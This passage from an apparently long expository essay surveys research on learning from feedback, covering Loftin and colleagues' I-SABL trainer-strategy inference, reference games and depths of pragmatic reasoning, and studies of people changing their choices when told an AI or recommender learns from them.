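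Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, turned this into a model. The trainer first judges whether the action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise scolds. After an action that really was right, the probabilities are:

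P(praise) = (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊)

P(scolding) = ε(1 − μ₋)

P(silence) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

For a wrong action, ε and 1 − ε change places. The pair μ₊ and μ₋ is the trainer's strategy, and it has the same role here as stance did on the lawn. With an error rate of 0.05, and a learner that starts with even odds that its action was right, silence has these meanings:

| Trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Silent after a right action | Silent after a wrong action | Probability that the action was right, given silence |
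|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and scolds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 0.14 |
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 0.86 |

Praise from any of the three trainers raises the probability that the action was right to 0.95, because how often a trainer speaks cancels out of the comparison.

Loftin and colleagues' basic learner, SABL, needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance. If its designer doesn't know the strategy, the cautious choice is to assume that the trainer both praises and scolds. SABL then ignores silence, which prevents it from misinterpreting silence but also from learning anything from it.

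### Inferring the strategy from past feedback

Their second learner, I-SABL, treats the strategy as unknown. It looks for the behavior λ that makes the whole history h of actions and feedback most probable, averaged over the possible strategies s:

P(h | λ) = Σ P(h | λ, s) P(s)

Suppose the three trainers in the table are equally likely. At first, silence gives the learner no information about whether a move was right, because it suggests a mistake if the trainer mostly praises and a correct move if she mostly scolds, and the two cancel out. Then the learner receives praise for running left when a rat appears on the left. If it takes the praise at face value, it can conclude that its two earlier moves in the same situation, both met with silence, were wrong. A trainer who mostly praises would very likely have said nothing about those mistakes, while the other two would probably have scolded,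 so the probability that she mostly praises rises to 0.98. The next time she is silent about a move in a new situation, the probability that the move was right falls from 1/2 to 0.14.

In practice, both μ values can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and there are too many possible behaviors to check one by one. I-SABL therefore starts with a guess at the behavior, works out which strategies would fit it, uses these to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. This standard technique is called expectation maximization.

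### Dogs, rats and human trainers

Loftin and colleagues tested the learners by having people train a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat could appear at any of twelve points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. Its moves had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so there were no loops to exploit.

The researchers classified each training session by whether the person responded to more than half of the right moves and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. In two studies with volunteers, some from dog-training communities, people mostly praised in 125 sessions, both praised and scolded in 93, mostly scolded in 6, and rarely responded in 3. Among paid online workers training the same dog, 85 percent of sessions used both praise and scolding and 14 percent used mostly praise. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference.

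In the first volunteer study, SABL assumed that trainers both praise and scold. It learned all twelve responses in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two learners that converted feedback into numbers and chose the action with the highest average. The gain presumably comes from treating feedback as evidence about which action is right, since this version of SABL ignores silence and so can't benefit from information about the trainer's strategy. SABL also counted only the trainer's last feedback on each move, so people could correct accidental feedback, whereas the other two learners added all the feedback together.

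The second study tested strategy inference directly. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50 percent of sessions and SABL in 23 percent. The two algorithms did not differ significantly in how quickly they got half or three quarters of the responses right. This is expected, because I-SABL can't interpret silence until it has learned some right answers from explicit feedback.

Only 26 people in the second study finished training a dog, and they began about three quarters of the sessions by mostly praising. That style of training favors I-SABL over SABL, which ignores all the information in the trainer's silence. I-SABL's advantage would probably be smaller among the online workers, most of whom responded to both right and wrong moves.

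Loftin and colleagues also simulated trainers in a larger grid, where the learner had to work out which of 192 behaviors the trainer had in mind. These are the average numbers of steps it took:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL, assumes both | SABL, assumes mostly praise | SABL, assumes mostly scolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and scolds | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | Usually failed |
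| Mostly scolds | 76 | 191 | Usually failed | 51 |

A learner that ignored silence needed more than twice as long with a one-sided trainer, and one that assumed the opposite strategy usually could not learn at all. A learner that inferred the strategy took little or no longer than one that knew it in advance, except perhaps with the trainer who mostly scolds, where the averages are too imprecise to be sure. I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit responses from that trainer, because it treated her growing silence as evidence that its actions were correct. However, these simulated trainers followed the model exactly and never changed their strategy.

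### Trainers who change their strategy

Some real trainers change strategy during a session. In the first volunteer study, people used the same strategy in both halves of the session about 85 percent of the time. The most common change was from mostly praising to both praising and scolding. One participant described rewarding every correct response at first, then only some once the dog had improved.

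A learner that has correctly concluded that silence means "wrong" will take the trainer's silence as criticism when she starts to skip praise for moves it has already mastered. With the numbers in the table, two silences outweigh one earlier word of praise, so the dog could start to doubt a correct move. Ho and colleagues' trainers also gave less praise as their dog improved, so the trainer's habit is unlikely to be rare.

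A better model would let the trainer's strategy depend on how well the learner is doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, start from the idea that feedback depends on the learner's current behavior. A trainer might praise a beginner's clumsy attempt but say nothing about a similar attempt a week later. Loftin and colleagues suggest extending their own model to allow for such changes but did not test the extension.

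A person's background could also help a learner guess her strategy before she gives any feedback. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to use mostly praise, as many professional dog trainers do. The relationship was weaker in the second study, where only four participants had no such experience.

### People who wonder where their examples came from

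People face a similar problem when they learn from examples. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, imagine someone who is learning how strong beer is. Her first four beers all have about 4.5 percent alcohol. If they are a random sample of the world's beers, their similarity suggests that beer is generally about that strong. But two of them are the same brand and all four are Australian, so they may be weak evidence about beer elsewhere.

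Under "strong sampling", the learner assumes that each example comes from the concept itself, so an example is more probable if the concept is narrow. Under "weak sampling", she assumes that she met the example by chance and then found out that it belongs. It can rule out concepts that don't include it, but it doesn't favor a narrow concept over a wide one. Navarro and colleagues mix the two:

P(x | h, θ) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|

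Here x is an example that fits the concept h, |h| is the number of things the concept covers, and |X| is the total number of things. The unknown θ is the probability that any given example is strongly sampled. The formula has the same form as Milli and Dragan's mixture of literal and pedagogic actions.

Suppose beers could have anything up to 10 percent alcohol, and the learner thinks it equally likely that they range from 4 to 5 percent or from 4 to 9. After the learner sees four beers between 4 and 5 percent, the narrow range has a probability of 0.998 if θ is 1, about 0.90 if θ is 0.1, and still 0.5 if θ is 0.

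In two experiments, Navarro and colleagues gave people examples that varied along one dimension and asked how far the category extended. They inferred a value of θ for each person from the answers. Most people's answers were consistent with a mixture of strong and weak sampling, but the weight given to each varied widely between people. The weight also changed with the structure of the examples, so people don't seem to bring one fixed assumption to every problem. This doesn't show that people estimate θ the way I-SABL estimates a trainer's strategy, because they may just have become more cautious when the examples looked similar.

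A high θ doesn't mean that the learner thinks she is being taught, either. Strong sampling only requires the examples to be drawn at random from the concept, whereas a teacher would pick the most useful ones, as in the earlier example of the even numbers.

Whether someone teaches well also depends on what he knows. Shafto, Eaves, Navarro and Perfors (2012) modeled learners who infer both whether an informant is knowledgeable and whether he is helpful. In a simple invented example, an informant answers questions that have two possible answers. If he knows the answer, he gives it when he wants to help and gives the other one when he wants to mislead. If he doesn't know, he guesses. Suppose the learner starts with even odds that he knows the answers and, independently, even odds that he wants to help. After one wrong answer, he is equally likely to be misleading her or guessing. After four wrong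 answers in a row, the probability that he is misleading her is 0.89, so she should believe the opposite of what he says next. If he instead gets two right and two wrong, he must be guessing.

The meaning of praise can also depend on what the trainer knows. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Meyer and others in which people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they thought the teacher didn't know their ability, and the reverse when they thought the teacher did. Presumably a teacher who praises someone for an easy success didn't expect much of them.

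### When estimating the strategy helps

The learner can catch the misleading informant only because she already knows the answers to the first four questions. A trainer's strategy is just as hard to infer without an independent check on the task. A learner that has received only silence may be doing everything right for a trainer who mostly scolds, or everything wrong for one who mostly praises. With the numbers in the first table, silence has a probability of 0.86 at every step in both cases, so more silence cannot distinguish them.

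If the learner initially thought the two trainers equally likely, a single word of praise for any move raises the probability that the trainer is the one who mostly praises to 0.9. The probability that an earlier move was right, if the trainer met it with silence, then falls from 1/2 to 0.21. In Loftin and colleagues' studies, the learner identified the trainer's strategy from explicit feedback like this, but it could also do so from the trainer's responses in a few situations where it already knows what to do.

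The learner also needs time with the same person. *Learning Something from Nothing* adds that the trainer must be consistent, since a strategy inferred from her first fifty responses is useful only if she still follows it in the next fifty. I-SABL had dozens of responses from one trainer, and even so its advantage appeared only late in training. The robot that gained nothing from a mixture of literal and pedagogic behavior saw only one demonstration. A household robot that lives with its owner for years would have far more to learn from, but her habits would also change over that time.

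## Reference games: speakers and listeners who reason to different depths

When a trainer says nothing, the learner has to think about what she would have said if he had been wrong. Listeners reason in a similar way about words, by asking what else the speaker could have said. Reference games test this on a small scale. A speaker and a listener look at the same few objects, and the speaker uses one word to tell the listener which object she means. Both want him to pick the right one. With so few words and objects, researchers can work out exactly what players who reason to different depths should do, and compare this with what people do.

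### One word for three objects

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker can say "blue," "green," "square" or "circle."

A literal listener goes only by what the words mean. "Circle" and "green" each fit one object, so he knows which object is meant. "Blue" fits two, and he can choose between them only by how likely he thought each was beforehand.

An informative speaker chooses her word with this listener in mind. If she means the blue circle, she says "circle," because "blue" would leave him with two candidates. If she means the green square, she says "green." No single word identifies the blue square, since "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so she uses either.

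A pragmatic listener expects the speaker to be informative. When he hears "blue," he reasons that she would have said "circle" if she had meant the blue circle, so she must mean the blue square. He reasons the same way when he hears "square."

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, made this into a model of real people, now known as the Rational Speech Act model. Their speaker only tends to choose the more informative word:

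P(w | o) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|)

P(o | w) ∝ P(w | o) P(o)

Here |w| is the number of objects that the word w fits, the sum runs over all the words true of the object o, and P(o) is the listener's prior probability that the speaker would mean o. This speaker says "circle" for the blue circle 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time. For the blue square, she says "blue" half the time and "square" half the time. If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a probability of 0.6. A literal listener would give it 0.5, and one who expected a perfectly informative speaker would give it 1.

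### When the two players don't match

Suppose the speaker means the blue square 20 percent of the time and each of the other objects 40 percent of the time. A literal speaker picks either true word at random. An informative speaker always picks the word that fits the fewest objects, and both listeners always pick the object they think most likely. These are the shares of rounds that the listener gets right:

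| | Informative speaker | Literal speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic listener | 1 | 0.6 |
| Literal listener | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The literal listener never picks the blue square, because he picks the blue circle when he hears "blue" and the green square when he hears "square", both of which are likelier than the blue square. He gets the other two objects right with either speaker. The pragmatic listener gets all three right with an informative speaker. But a literal speaker says "blue" for half of the blue circles and "square" for half of the green squares, and the pragmatic listener wrongly picks the blue square each time.

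The results follow Milli and Dragan's ranking for players one level apart. With these priors, the pragmatic listener does better than the literal one if more than half of speakers are informative. If speakers mean the blue square only one time in ten, that threshold rises to about 78 percent. If all three objects are equally likely, the pragmatic listener loses nothing by mistaking a literal speaker for an informative one, because both listeners get 2/3 of the rounds right with a literal speaker.

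A listener who plays several rounds with the same person can infer which kind of speaker she is. Informative speakers say "circle" or "green" in 80 percent of rounds and literal speakers in 40 percent. If he starts out thinking the two kinds are equally likely and then hears one of these words three rounds in a row, the probability that she is informative rises to 8/9. If she then says "blue," he should give the blue square a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.5 if this had been their first round. He doesn't need feedback on his earlier choices, because "circle" and "green" each fit only one object.

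The listener does need to know how often the speaker means each object. A literal speaker who means the blue square 20 percent of the time says "blue" and "square" 30 percent of the time each, and "circle" and "green" 20 percent each. An informative speaker who means the blue square 60 percent of the time uses the four words at those same rates. If the listener knows neither her stance nor how often she means each object, he can't tell the two explanations apart from her words alone, however many he hears. He could if he saw which objects she meant, because only a literal speaker ever says "blue" for the blue circle.

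### Two levels apart

Some games need more reasoning. In *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) analyze one adapted from an experiment by Vogel and colleagues. One face has only a mustache, one has glasses and a mustache, and one has a hat and glasses. The speaker can say "mustache," "glasses" or "hat."

"Glasses" should mean the face with glasses and a mustache, because the speaker would have said "hat" for the other face with glasses. A speaker who expects her listener to see this will always say "glasses" for that face. "Mustache" then has to mean the face with only a mustache, but a listener can be sure of this only if he reasons one level further.

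To see what happens when the players' depths of reasoning differ by more, suppose the speaker means the face with only a mustache 10 percent of the time, the one with glasses and a mustache 40 percent, and the one with a hat and glasses 50 percent. The level-1 speaker is informative in the sense above, so she considers only how many faces a word fits. The level-2 speaker chooses her words for the level-1 listener, who is the pragmatic listener, and the level-2 listener assumes he is hearing the level-2 speaker.

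| | Level-0 speaker | Level-1 speaker | Level-2 speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 listener | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Level-1 listener | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Level-2 listener | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A listener can reason through too many levels. The level-1 speaker says "mustache" half the time when she means the face with glasses and a mustache. When she does, the level-2 listener picks the wrong face, because he thinks she would have said "glasses" for that one.

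A listener can also reason through too few levels. The level-2 speaker always says "glasses" for the face with glasses and a mustache, but the literal listener always takes "glasses" to mean the face with the hat, which is likelier. The literal listener does better with a literal speaker, who says "mustache" half the time for the face with the mustache, and the listener happens to interpret that word correctly. The level-2 speaker's extra reasoning makes communication worse because the literal listener can't follow it.

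Milli and Dragan's rule that it is safer to read someone too literally than too pragmatically holds for neighboring levels in this table, but it can fail when the players are more than one level apart. A literal (level-0) listener with a level-2 speaker gets 50 percent right, while a level-2 listener with a literal speaker gets 55 percent.

### Whether another round of reasoning helps

If both players go a level deeper together, we might expect them to understand each other better, or at least no worse. Zaslavsky and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed. In their analysis, leaving aside the cost of using a word, the speaker chooses each word with probability proportional to the listener's belief in the right object, raised to a power α. They prove that further rounds never lower this sum:

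G = H(word | object) + α × E[log L(object | word)]

The last term measures how well the listener understands, as the average logarithm of the probability L that he gives to the right object. The entropy H measures how random the speaker's choice of word is once she knows which object she means. Only the sum is sure not to fall, so understanding can get worse while her words become more random. This can happen only in the speaker's half of each round, because the listener's half never reduces understanding.

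Suppose two drawings are equally likely, and each of two vague words suits a different drawing better. Suppose also that a literal listener who hears either word gives odds of 9 to 1 on the drawing it suits better. If α is 1/2, the speaker chooses the better word with odds of only 3 to 1, the square root of 9. A listener who knows this also gives odds of 3 to 1, the next speaker chooses the better word with odds of about 1.7 to 1, and the words gradually lose their meaning. If α is 2, the first speaker's odds are 81 to 1 and the next speaker's are 6,561 to 1. If α is 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1.

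Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 is the turning point for a class of such games in which all objects are equally likely, there are as many words as objects, and no word is completely false of any object. Words that are false of some objects limit how much meaning can be lost. In the lawn example, more rounds helped even at α = 1 because nobody ever walks on forbidden grass.

They also compared the model with the choices of people who played the listener in the game with the faces. The fit improved over the first few rounds of reasoning and then got worse. The standard model fitted best after one round, with a correlation of 0.98. A variant in which speakers also favor words they use often overall fitted almost as well (0.97), but needed five rounds. So we can't infer much about how many rounds people actually go through from the number in the best-fitting model alone.

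### How much of this do listeners do?

In Frank and Goodman's experiment, 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular object, and 263 others heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. Another group bet on the object after hearing a word they didn't know, which gave an estimate of the prior probability that a speaker would mean each object. The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Without the easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100 percent, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

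This evidence for pragmatic listeners is weaker than it looks. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, point out that only about 17 percent of the trials resembled the game with the blue square. In about a third, the word fitted just one object, and in around 40 percent, reasoning could not settle which object the speaker meant. A listener who never thought about the speaker would also have matched most of the predictions.

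Sikos and colleagues therefore compared the pragmatic model with a literal one that used the same measured priors. In their first experiment, over 3,000 people each played a single round with pictures of fish, boots, tables and mitts in blue, green, orange and purple. The literal model's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89 and the pragmatic model's at 0.87, a small but statistically reliable difference.

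The most informative rounds had, for example, a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A pragmatic listener should pick the blue boot after either "blue" or "boot." The figures are from all three experiments, for this type of picture:

| Experiment | Picked the blue boot after "blue" | After "boot" |
|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 46% |
| Second | 64% | 45% |
| Third, with a bomb to defuse | 61% | 37% |

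People seem to have reasoned somewhat pragmatically after a color word but not after a shape word, a difference neither model predicts. Sikos and colleagues think the first experiment's result for color words was a fluke, since an earlier study by other researchers had also found a preference for the pragmatic choice. People rated the task as more engaging with the story about the bomb, but the story didn't make them more pragmatic.

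In other rounds, the objects were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt. An informative speaker who meant the mitt would say "mitt," so a listener who hears "blue" should pick one of the boots. Yet 79 percent of listeners in the first experiment picked the mitt, the object that stood out. The pragmatic model still fitted these choices well, but only because the measured prior for the mitt was high enough to outweigh the inference from the speaker's choice of word.

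The speakers were much more cooperative than the listeners assumed. In the first experiment, 94 percent of speakers describing an object like the blue mitt used the shape word, and 90 percent of those describing an object like the green boot used the color word. Given these figures, if all three objects are equally likely, a listener should give the blue boot a probability of 0.84 after hearing "blue" and 0.87 after hearing "boot". A listener who always chose the blue boot after either word would be right in about 95 percent of rounds, compared with 81 percent for a literal listener who guesses whenever a word fits two objects. Listeners evidently reasoned through too few levels. They were less pragmatic after the shape word than after the color word, even though they had slightly more reason to be pragmatic after the shape word. But each listener played only once and so could not learn how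 speakers behaved.

### One model for everybody, or several

To study individuals, Franke and Degen (2016) had each person play 66 rounds in *Reasoning in Reference Games*. The objects were monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves, and the speaker could send a picture of a monster or a hat, but not of a robot or a scarf.

In a simple round, the speaker's message might be a red hat when a robot and a green monster are both wearing one. The hat is the only message she can send for the robot, but she could also have sent "green monster" for the monster. Even a listener who thinks she picks a true message at random should prefer the robot, because she would always send the hat for the robot but only half the time for the monster. Franke and Degen call a listener who reasons this way an exhaustive listener.

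In a complex round, the objects might be a purple monster in a red hat, a green monster in a red hat and a purple monster in a scarf, and the message might be the red hat. This has the same structure as the game with the blue square. A speaker who chose at random would send the red hat half the time for either monster wearing it, so the exhaustive listener can only guess. The pragmatic listener reasons that an informative speaker would have sent "green monster" for the green one, so he picks the purple monster in the red hat.

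On average, listeners chose the right object in 77 percent of simple rounds and 57 percent of complex ones. A single model, with informative speakers and pragmatic listeners, fitted the average choices in both roles almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997. Franke and Degen then estimated how many people of each type their data suggested:

| | Literal | One step beyond literal | Two steps beyond literal |
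|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 12% | 84% (informative) | 4% |
| Listeners | 30% | 56% (exhaustive) | 14% (pragmatic) |

So the model that fitted the average listener well described only about one listener in seven. The average would be 57 percent if everybody had a slight preference for the right answer, but also if 14 percent of people always solved the complex rounds and everyone else guessed. Individuals were fairly consistent. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that people in each type of round either chose more or less at random or picked the right object at least three quarters of the time.

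A model with a mixture of types can fit a wider range of data, so Franke and Degen compared models using a method that penalizes this flexibility. For listeners, the evidence favored the mixture by more than 30 billion to one over a model in which 95 percent of people are pragmatic. For speakers, the evidence slightly favored a model in which 95 percent are informative over the mixture, by about 4 to 1, but it counted strongly against a model in which 99 percent are. The estimates depend on the assumptions that nobody changes type during the game and that everyone is equally prone to error.

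If these proportions are roughly right, the most common mismatch in this game is between an informative speaker and a listener who expects too little of her. This was the less harmful of the two mismatches in the game with the blue square.

### Right answers for other reasons

People can pick the right object without reasoning about the speaker. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, repeated Franke and Degen's listener experiment and then asked people to explain two of their choices. For the simple round, about 27 percent of the explanations gave some reason other than guessing or thinking about what else the speaker could have said. Many of these people had chosen the object that looked most like the message. In one example, the robot's hat, unlike the monster's, faced the same way as the hat in the message. Most people who gave such reasons scored nearly perfectly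 on the simple rounds, so they looked like good reasoners from their choices alone.

Mayn and Demberg changed the game in several ways to see how much this mattered. They measured how much higher the odds of a right answer were in simple rounds than in complex ones:

| Version | Odds in simple rounds, relative to complex ones |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 8.7 times |
| Different features left without a message | 1.6 times, not reliably above 1 |
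| A message for every feature | 3.2 times |
| Colored shapes | 3.5 times |

In the third and most informative version, the speaker can also send "robot," so a red hat could equally mean the robot or the monster, and reasoning about the speaker can't settle which. People still picked the supposedly right object more often in these rounds. When they explained their choice by something other than reasoning about alternatives or guessing, they picked that object 89 percent of the time.

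With colored shapes, hardly anyone mentioned resemblance, and most people said they had either guessed or reasoned about the alternatives. Three of the four groups that Mayn and Demberg found in the scores still roughly matched Franke and Degen's listener types. The conclusion that the population is mixed therefore still holds, but the original pictures probably led to some people being misclassified.

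Mayn and Demberg acknowledge that explanations can be inaccurate, since people may invent a reason afterwards. But the explanations did correlate with people's choices. Of those who described the right reasoning for a simple round, 89 percent had chosen the right object both times they saw that round, compared with 32 percent of those who said they had guessed.

In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026), Mayn and Demberg tested 254 people with the colored shapes, 167 of whom also took tests of other abilities. People who were better at logical reasoning, or at working out what others think and feel, drew more pragmatic inferences. They found no evidence that working memory made a difference. How deeply an observer reasons thus seems to depend partly on his own abilities, as well as on what he believes about the speaker.

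### Adjusting to the speaker

Interpreting someone literally can also be sensible. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) found that people were less likely to interpret an ambiguous message pragmatically when it came from a child rather than an adult. They also describe a study by Beltrama and Schwarz in which people interpreted prices and times more precisely when a "nerdy" character stated them. Listeners in both studies adjusted their interpretation to the speaker before seeing how that person used words.

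Listeners don't always adjust in the best way. Mayn and Demberg describe an earlier experiment in which the speaker was a simple, literal computer program, and the researchers explained to participants how it worked. The best response was to reason like Franke and Degen's exhaustive listener, for whom the red hat in the simple round is twice as likely to mean the robot as the monster. Participants didn't use such differences and treated the possible objects as equally likely.

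The exhaustive listeners in Franke and Degen's study behaved as if they expected a speaker who chose at random, but people who actually faced such a speaker behaved differently, so the exhaustive listeners may not have had that expectation. Mayn and Demberg suggest that a listener's type may describe how hard a problem they can solve, but not how they solve it. A model can therefore classify people's choices correctly and still be wrong about what they believe about the speaker.

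### Different words and different possibilities

Two players who reason to the same depth can still misunderstand each other if they start from different assumptions, though some differences are harmless. A pragmatic listener who is wrong about how often the speaker means the blue square still picks the right object every time if the speaker is perfectly informative. With Frank and Goodman's noisier speaker, a small error in the listener's prior causes a fairly small error in his conclusion. If she means the blue square 20 percent of the time but he thinks it is 25 percent, with the other two objects equally likely in both cases, he gives the blue square a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.43 after hearing "blue".

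A difference in vocabulary can lower accuracy much more. Suppose the speaker is as informative as she can be but doesn't know the word "circle." She has to say "blue" for the blue circle, and a pragmatic listener who thinks she knows the word will pick the blue square. With the original priors, he gets only 60 percent of rounds right, as he did with a literal speaker. Reasoning through more levels doesn't help, because every speaker he imagines would say "circle." If he knows which word she is missing, he gets 90 percent right without reasoning any deeper.

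A listener therefore needs to interpret a child who doesn't know "circle" differently from a child who picks true words at random. When either child says "blue," she more probably means the blue circle. But when the child who doesn't know "circle" says "square," she must mean the blue square, since she would have said "green" for the green one. The child who picks at random more probably means the green square. An adult who interprets every child literally will misunderstand the child who doesn't know "circle" whenever she says "square."

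Teachers can make a similar mistake about which possibilities a learner is considering. Suppose a teacher wants to convey "even numbers" and thinks the learner is deciding between that and "multiples of ten." She offers 4 and 8, which rule out multiples of ten. But the learner is also considering "multiples of four." If he only rules out concepts that don't fit the examples, he is left with even numbers and multiples of four. If he assumes that she knows what he is considering, he concludes that she means multiples of four, because she would have included a number such as 6 if she had meant all even numbers.

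The learner goes wrong here because he trusts the teacher to have chosen well for him, but she chose well for the learner she had in mind. She can discover his mistake by asking him for more examples. If he offers 12, 16 and 20, which are all even, she may notice that they are also all multiples of 4 and show him 6.

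## People who know that an algorithm is learning from their choices

Speakers in a reference game choose a word only so that the listener will understand it. Someone who skips a song on a streaming service usually does so because she doesn't want to hear it, but she may also know that the service will learn from the skip, and choose with that in mind. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) point out that developers commonly assume people don't do this. They assume a person's reaction to a recommendation depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm that produced it, which makes the developers literal observers.

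Researchers can test this assumption by giving everyone the same task and telling only some of them that a machine will learn from their choices. Any difference between the groups must then come from that information. Ho and colleagues asked people in the colored-tile experiments to show a partner something, but in this design researchers don't ask anyone to teach. If people start teaching when they hear about a learner, they have chosen to do so themselves.

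### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money from the current offer would accept any amount above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the sum.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people respond to such offers and told some of them that their choices would train an AI to make offers. (This Ho is not the researcher who designed the colored tiles.) The study had five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from WashU, the researchers' university. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers,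 whether or not they could benefit from the training.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same team, describes two such experiments. In the first, 213 people each played 24 rounds in which a partner, described as either an AI or another participant, offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and reminded them in each round with a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training. Those told about the training accepted fewer unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did, but about as many fair ones.

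The second experiment added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, and did not detectably differ from people who expected to face the AI themselves. Both groups of trainers also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, mainly because they were less willing to accept offers of $4.

The published test statistics allow a rough estimate of the size of the change. If acceptance rates were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen trainer would have accepted fewer unfair offers than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 60 percent of the time in the first experiment and just under 70 percent in the second. The announcement clearly changed average behavior, but an observer could not tell much from one person's rejections about whether that person had heard it.

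Rejecting an offer also cost people very little. They received 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, and less than a cent on average. People who expected to face the AI might therefore have been giving up a little money to get better offers in the later session, when the rate would be 15 percent.

### After the training ended

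In the 2024 study, Treiman and colleagues invited people back for a second session and told them their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that the new behavior had become a habit.

If people believed what the researchers told them, these later rejections can't have been teaching, since there was nothing left to teach. An observer who saw only the second session might conclude that the trainers had always objected to unfair offers more strongly than other people did. These rejections also complicate testing for teaching by removing the audience, because behavior that began as teaching and became a habit will continue without one.

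### What the trainers were trying to do

Someone who trains an AI to make offers may reject a low one because she thinks the AI ought to be fair or because she wants more money from it later. People who trained the AI for others couldn't gain from it directly, which suggests that they cared about fairness. But Treiman and colleagues mention that these people might have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return. They suggest running the experiment without a later session, so that no one could benefit from other people's training.

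Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separate the two motives by changing the AI's role. The AI would learn to respond to offers, and some participants would make those offers in a later session. People rejected unfair offers, although a selfish trainer should accept any offer, even $1, because she gets the money now and teaches the AI to accept the low offers she will make later.

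This is good evidence that most of them weren't training the AI for their own profit. It is weaker evidence that they were teaching it fairness, since people also reject unfair offers when there is no AI to train. They may not have thought through what the AI would learn, like the dog owners whose praise accidentally rewarded walking in circles. Treiman and colleagues think people relied on intuition rather than calculation. Kool likewise told the university that participants in the 2024 study might just have been "taking the easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

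People also have to take in that a machine is learning from them. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could agree to have their choices used for training and could read about how this would work. Most agreed, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, longer explanations didn't affect how long people spent reading or how much their behavior changed.

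But people chose whether to read the information, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness or AI. Researchers could test whether reading itself changes people by requiring a random half to read it. Either way, a company that asks for consent will probably collect data from some people who are thinking about the learner and many who are not. A record of who opened the explanation would give an observer some evidence of who is in each group.

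### A music player with random songs

It is hard to tell on a real music service whether people are adapting to the algorithm, because the algorithm also adapts to them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, avoided this problem by building a player that chose songs at random, whatever the listener did. They analyzed data from 657 people, who each used the player for two five-minute sessions.

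At the start, half of the participants read that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The rest read that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, a third of participants also learned that the system would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to how long they listened to each song. The remaining third were told only to act as they would on a service such as Spotify. These were the average effects in the second session, with each group compared to people who did not get that message:

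| Behavior | Expected recommendations | Told that likes matter more | Told that listening time matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 more | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | 3.0 more | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping ahead | 6.9 more | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Average listening time per song | About a fifth shorter | No reliable change | No reliable change |
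| Variation in listening time between songs | About a quarter smaller | Smaller, but not reliably | Larger, but not reliably |

People told that likes matter more rated 11.7 songs on average, while those told that listening time matters more rated 6.4. A literal observer would conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music, though both groups' songs came from the same random selection.

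Cen and colleagues describe these listeners with a simple model. A naive listener responds to each song in whatever way she enjoys most at that moment. A strategic listener chooses her responses B₁, B₂ and so on to maximize her enjoyment over all T songs, Z₁ to Z_T:

E[U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

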